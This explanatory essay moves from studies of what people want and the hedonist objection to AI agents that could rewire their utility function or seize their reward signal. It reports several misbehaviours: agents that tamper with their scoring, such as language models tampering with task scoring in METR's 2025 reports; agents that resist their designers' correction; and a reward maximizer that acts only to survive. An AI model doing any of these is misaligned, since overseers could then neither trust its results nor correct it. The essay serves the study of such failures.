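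In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz and Miles Kimball, with Nichole Szembrot, extended the list to 136 aspects of well-being. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that gave them more of some aspects and less of others, and estimated how much a small increase in each was worth. Happiness and life satisfaction were worth a lot, but so were aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and people's moral values. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) continues this research. Because the estimates are marginal utilities, they show what people would like a little more of, given what they already have, rather than what they would keep if they had to give up everything else.

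### Whether these preferences are mistakes

A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake, can accept all these results but deny that they reveal what people ultimately want. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that our desire for pleasure leads us to form all our other desires. On his account, we care about reality and friendship because caring about them has usually been pleasant, and we go on caring even when we imagine a machine that could give us pleasure without them. Sharon Hewitt argued in 2009 that we shouldn't treat our reactions to thought experiments as direct evidence of what is valuable, because they come before reflection and we can't see where they came from.

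This may be a correct account of where many desires come from. Pleasure also plausibly explains part of why people refuse, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Connecting to the machine would be frightening, and people avoid short-term distress even when they would gain by accepting it, as when they put off going to the dentist. But it is harder to show that pleasure explains all of the refusals. If someone knowingly turns down greater pleasure, a psychological hedonist has to say that she is acting on an unconscious desire for pleasure, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that.

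How a desire began also doesn't settle what the person now wants. Parents don't love their children as a means of spreading genes. Similarly, a woman may have come to love her friends because their company was pleasant, but now want them to be real and to do well, even if that means less pleasure for her.

The study of job and college choices gives some evidence against the simplest version of the indirect story, in which people give up pleasure now to get more of it later. Benjamin and colleagues asked some students which option would make them happier over their whole lives, and others which would make them feel happier in the first few minutes after choosing. In both groups, students' choices conflicted with their answers 22% of the time. If people were only sacrificing immediate pleasure for long-term happiness, the conflicts should have mostly disappeared in the group asked about their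 whole lives.

The hedonist can instead say that these people are making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that seem more rational or are easy to measure, such as salaries. This could explain why, in all seven scenarios involving money, participants in the 2012 study favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Someone who takes the better-paid job, sleeps badly and regrets it may agree that she was mistaken by her own standards. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the opposite possibility, that scientists have misunderstood what people want. A student who chooses a practical career to support her parents may know exactly how much happiness she is giving up and never regret it.

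To call her choice a mistake too, the hedonist must claim that she morally ought to care only about pleasure. Some philosophers still defend that claim, and the weaknesses of the experience machine as a test have made it harder to dismiss. But the axioms of expected utility theory don't support it. Even a hedonist might tell her to stay away from the stimulator, if that hedonist values everyone's pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, a person who wants the greatest total happiness could do more good outside the machine by persuading two others to enter it.

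## Whether a utility maximizer would rewire its own reward

The stimulator would change how a person feels but not what she wants, whereas an agent that can edit its own goals could change what it wants. Suppose a machine's utility function counts the diamonds it makes. The machine can mine, which will produce ten diamonds, or it can rewrite its utility function to return 1,000 whatever happens and make none.

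Suppose a machine whose utility function counts diamonds can either mine or rewrite that function. Its present function gives mining a score of 10 and rewriting a score of 0, because rewriting produces no diamonds. The rewritten function would give rewriting a score of 1,000, but the machine has to choose before it has rewritten anything. If it chooses by its present function, it will mine. The 1,000 would sway it only if its present function assigned value to high utility readings instead of diamonds.

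Similarly, suppose a pill would leave a woman perfectly content whatever happened to her friends. If she cares about them now, she has a reason to refuse it, because she would stop minding their troubles. The machine's rewrite would also go further than any collapse considered so far. A function that returns 1,000 for every outcome ranks no outcome above another, so the machine would end up with no values rather than a single value.

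### Three ways to define value

Whether a machine reasons like this depends on how its designers tell it to evaluate plans. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three definitions of a plan's value. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, and it can make any change at any time. Real systems could do much less, so a proof that this agent does not change its goals also covers weaker agents.

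A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if modifying itself could not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how modifying itself would affect its future actions.

To apply these definitions to the diamond machine, suppose that rewriting takes only a moment and the machine could still mine afterwards. It wouldn't mine, because it would no longer care about diamonds.

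| Type of agent | Value of mining without rewriting | Value of rewriting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Mines |

The hedonistic agent always has this incentive. In the model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less by a discount factor γ. A function that returns 1 at every step therefore gives a total of

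1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the highest total possible, so no other plan can beat it.

The ignorant agent expects to go on mining whether or not it rewrites its utility function, so it is indifferent. It might rewrite the function by accident and never mine another diamond. The realistic agent foresees that rewriting the function could stop it from mining, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will keep choosing actions that are optimal by the original utility function. It may still modify itself, for example to calculate faster, but not in ways that would leave it with fewer diamonds.

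They admit it is nearly a tautology that an agent that maximizes its original utility function will do well by that function. The result is still useful because it means designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which could also discourage harmless improvements.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate a limit of the theorem with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A realistic agent won't use the command, since it would then play worse chess. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it reports a win. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this kind of interference with incoming evidence.

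### Why an agent would protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to keep its goals unchanged, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent work towards it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this goal-content integrity. The argument covers only final goals, so the diamond machine would still abandon one mine for a richer one. Bostrom thinks that for software, protecting a final goal is in a sense more basic than survival. The machine would have little reason to resist deletion if an exact copy carried on mining.

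The argument applies equally to an agent with many values, since maximizing utility does not make such an agent more willing to give one up. Suppose a woman's utility function has terms for friends, music and learning, and someone offers to remove her interest in music. If she accepted, she would later spend no time on music, which is a loss by her present utility function.

However, she has only an instrumental reason to protect her values, so other considerations can outweigh it. If a trader offered the diamond machine twelve diamonds to accept the rewrite, it should agree, since it could make only ten by refusing. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals:

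- It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal.
- Others might care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It might want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Storing or processing part of its utility function might cost more than that part is worth.

A maximizer can have reason to delete a value that might still affect a decision if storing it uses resources. Suppose that keeping a value in memory lowers utility by 0.1 units, and that the value has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever changing a decision, in which case it would add 50 units. Its expected benefit is 0.05 units, less than the 0.1 lost by keeping it, so the maximizer should delete it. This would remove concerns that almost never matter, but not a value such as friendship, which affects what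 the woman does every week.

People often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are and want to be able to revise their beliefs about them. Unlike the diamond machine, a woman who suspects she has misjudged how much she cares about music has a reason to stay open to change.

The goal protection that keeps an agent from rewiring itself can also keep its designers from correcting it. If the designers of a realistic diamond machine realize they should have asked for sapphires, the machine will resist the correction because it would lead to fewer diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent whose utility function is designed to change as it learns may disable its own learning to preserve its current function.

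### Agents that maximize a reward signal

The diamond machine's utility function concerns diamonds, whereas in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, an agent's utility is the reward it receives. Such an agent can gain by seizing control of its reward signal, without changing its goal. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, says that this behavior, called wireheading, is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximizer to do.

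Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine this question with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

The reward maximizer programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Ignoring the box is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the most it could get in a world without a box is 1. It will therefore use the box once

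p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes 2/3. If honest work earns 0.9, p may have to reach about 0.91. An agent that earns more from honest work may need stronger evidence before it switches to the box, but it will still switch, because exploring can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

Ring and Orseau argue that two of the other agents would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent whose success is judged only by its observations will fake those observations if that is quicker. A prediction-seeking agent will feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because observations it has written itself can't teach it about the rest of the world. They offer arguments for these claims, not full proofs, and suggest that an agent is safe from the box if it wants something the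 box can't supply.

A reward maximizer that controls its own signal may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. Once the agent has secured the maximum reward, it only has to stop anyone from changing its program. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, they argue that the optimal reward maximizer acts exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. It can still watch the world for threats while it receives false rewards.

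Of these formal results, this is perhaps the closest to the fear that a maximizer will end up pursuing one thing. But the agent valued only its reward from the start. If its designers cared about anything else, the loss came from their choice of reward signal, as it does when someone decides to count only money.

### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Daniel Dewey proposed an alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). It uses a utility function over whole histories of its actions and observations to rank the futures it could bring about, and it receives no reward.

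A machine built to make diamonds has no reason to take control of the hardware that calculates its utilities. Critics object that any real machine must contain such hardware and could take control of its output. But the machine would judge that plan by its present utility function, which gives a low score to a future in which it tampers with its hardware and makes no diamonds. It uses the hardware to choose, but its goal is to make diamonds, not to raise the hardware's output, just as the mother who saves her son from the truck uses her own mind but isn't trying to please it.

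A more serious difficulty is that a history contains only what the agent does and sees. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* points out that an agent with a utility function over its inputs can't aim at anything it can't observe. If the function counts the diamonds the agent sees, the agent can raise its score by putting a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera. Including actions in the history helps, because the function can then give a lower score to seeing diamonds after holding up a photograph than to seeing them after digging. But the designers would have to anticipate every way of faking the evidence.

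Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to avoid this by having the agent infer a model of the world from its history and then apply its utility function to that model. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Since he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

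One of his formal examples works like a light that stays on or off for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step, the agent guesses the light's next state and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can also override its own display and see whatever it likes. If it keeps watching, it will be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, which gives an average of

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

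If the agent permanently overrides the display, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. Making the display match its guesses wouldn't help, because its utility depends on the light as its model represents it. So the agent leaves the display alone.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has given examples rather than a general proof. The light is also partly unpredictable, which gives the agent a reason to keep watching it. In a fully predictable world, the agent would gain nothing from further observations once it had an accurate model.

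The designers must also describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like. Suppose the utility is 1 if a man named John Smith is healthy. The agent then has to find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds nothing, it fails. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard observes that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But that person doesn't want to be shot, whereas an agent whose utility function refers to the wrong part of its model will deliberately pursue the wrong thing.

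### Learning a goal from reward

It is hard to write down a utility function for a vague goal such as making people happy, and much easier to reward an agent when it does well. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to combine the convenience of reward with the safety of a utility function. Their agent treats reward as evidence about what its designers want, and tries to achieve what they want instead of maximizing the reward.

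Treating reward as evidence of what the designers want isn't enough to stop an agent from rewiring its reward. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its designers want it to win, in which case losing has a utility of −1, and a 1/3 chance that they want it to lose, in which case losing has a utility of 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Now suppose the agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor to show a reward of 1. It reasons that a lost game can earn a reward of 1 only if the designers wanted a loss. It therefore expects to become certain that they did and gives this plan a value of 1, even though it would be arranging the evidence to support the easier goal. Everitt and Hutter show that, without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

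They therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will see reward r in state s, allowing for anything wrong with its sensors. Let C(r | s) be the probability, according to its current beliefs about the goal, that r is the true utility of s. It may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

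Fixing the sensor breaks this rule. The agent would be certain to see a reward of 1 after losing, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. It may still lose honestly, but that has an expected utility of

(2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3

so it prefers the neutral position.

The restriction lets the agent learn from rewards but not choose in advance what it will learn from them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should make you more confident that there is some, but deciding to look should not, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes is cheating. They relate the restriction to a principle of conservation in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when agents that learn their values have a reason to influence what they learn.

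They also ran a small simulation with twenty states, one for each combination of five situations and four reward-sensor conditions. In one condition, the sensor always showed the maximum reward of 3. The ordinary reward maximizer chose a state with that condition every time. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states in which the sensor worked properly, and the agent chose among those by expected utility.

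The theorem behind this result assumes that the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor works, and that at least one action satisfies the rule. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build a realistic agent that meets the first assumption. The theorem covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but doesn't rule out tampering by accident or by somebody else. Everitt and Hutter call their results a "tentative starting point".

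### Whether the problem is solved

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" for rational, self-improving optimizers above a certain level of ability. He disagrees with the many people who expect such machines to choose not to wirehead.

Both of his historical examples come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. One night it changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It could then succeed by doing nothing, and it shut itself off. Another time, a rule emerged that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers. It soon had a very high rating without contributing anything.

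Lenat responded by putting the code that scored the rules where Eurisko couldn't change it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but not for superintelligent ones, which could break through the protection or persuade someone to remove it. He also considers letting an agent change its reward function temporarily and then resetting it, but the agent could make one temporary change after another.

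Eurisko shows that a program which can change its own rules won't automatically behave like a realistic agent. It doesn't refute the argument that agents protect their present goals, because it evaluated its behaviour by whatever rules it had at the time, much as a hedonistic agent does. The theorem describes what would happen if designers succeeded in building a realistic agent, and Yampolskiy's doubts are partly about whether they can.

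Some of his human examples are less convincing. He counts counterfeiting money as a kind of wireheading, but a counterfeiter usually wants to buy real things, and she does it by deceiving other people about what the money is worth, without changing how she measures value herself.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is most plausible when a machine's utility function refers to a signal without its designers realizing it. Suppose the diamond machine learned its goal from examples, and a camera counted the diamonds in each one. Because the camera always worked, the examples fit the goal of raising the camera's count as well as they fit the goal of making diamonds. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the machine can interfere with the camera.

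| Plan | Diamonds made | Camera's count |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | 10 | 10 |
| Give the camera a false picture | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite the utility function and do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A machine that values diamonds will mine them, while one that values the camera's count will show the camera a false picture. Neither machine will rewrite its utility function, because that plan scores 0 under either goal. So an agent can protect its goals perfectly and still wirehead. The machine that values the camera's count will also resist any attempt to make it value diamonds instead.

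Having several values wouldn't prevent a machine from rewiring its own reward. Suppose it cared about a dozen goods but learned to measure each with a separate meter. It could take control of all twelve meters and spend the rest of its time guarding them. Its utility function would still have twelve terms, but none would be about the goods its designers had in mind.

When an objective omits a good, the machine neglects it, as the scheduling program neglected the woman's friends. Here the designers have included every good, but the machine pursues evidence of each good instead of the good itself. Model-based utility functions would help if designers could specify diamonds, rather than pictures of diamonds, in whatever model the machine learns, as Hibbard's approach assumes they can.

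### What training by reward produces

The theoretical reward maximizer chooses whatever leads to the most reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that training a system with reward need not produce an agent of that kind. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the system so that it is more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. This can happen without the system wanting the reward or even representing it.

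Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits of thought that were active at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns how the button works, it might realize that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing it. But if it cares about rubbish and not about the button, it has no reason to want that change. Similarly, a person can know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and avoid it because she doesn't want to become someone who lives for heroin.

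This is the argument for goal preservation again, applied to whatever goals training has produced. It shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it's unlikely. If the robot happens to press the button during training, the reward will make it more likely to press it again. Similarly, a rat learns to want the current from Olds and Milner's lever only after pressing it. A system that understands how its trainers score it may also do better in training by thinking about the score, and training will then strengthen those thoughts.

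In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that several leading language models had sometimes tampered with the scoring of their tasks instead of doing the work. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to misbehave in other ways.

These findings are evidence against assuming that trained systems will care only about the task their designers had in mind, but they don't show that the models value reward for its own sake. A model might tamper because similar shortcuts succeeded in training, without any general desire for a high score, which would fit Turner's account. To test for such a desire, researchers could offer a model a way to raise its score that was unlike anything rewarded in training and that required giving up something else it seemed to value. If the model reliably chose the score across many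 different tasks, that would be much better evidence that it was pursuing the reward signal itself.
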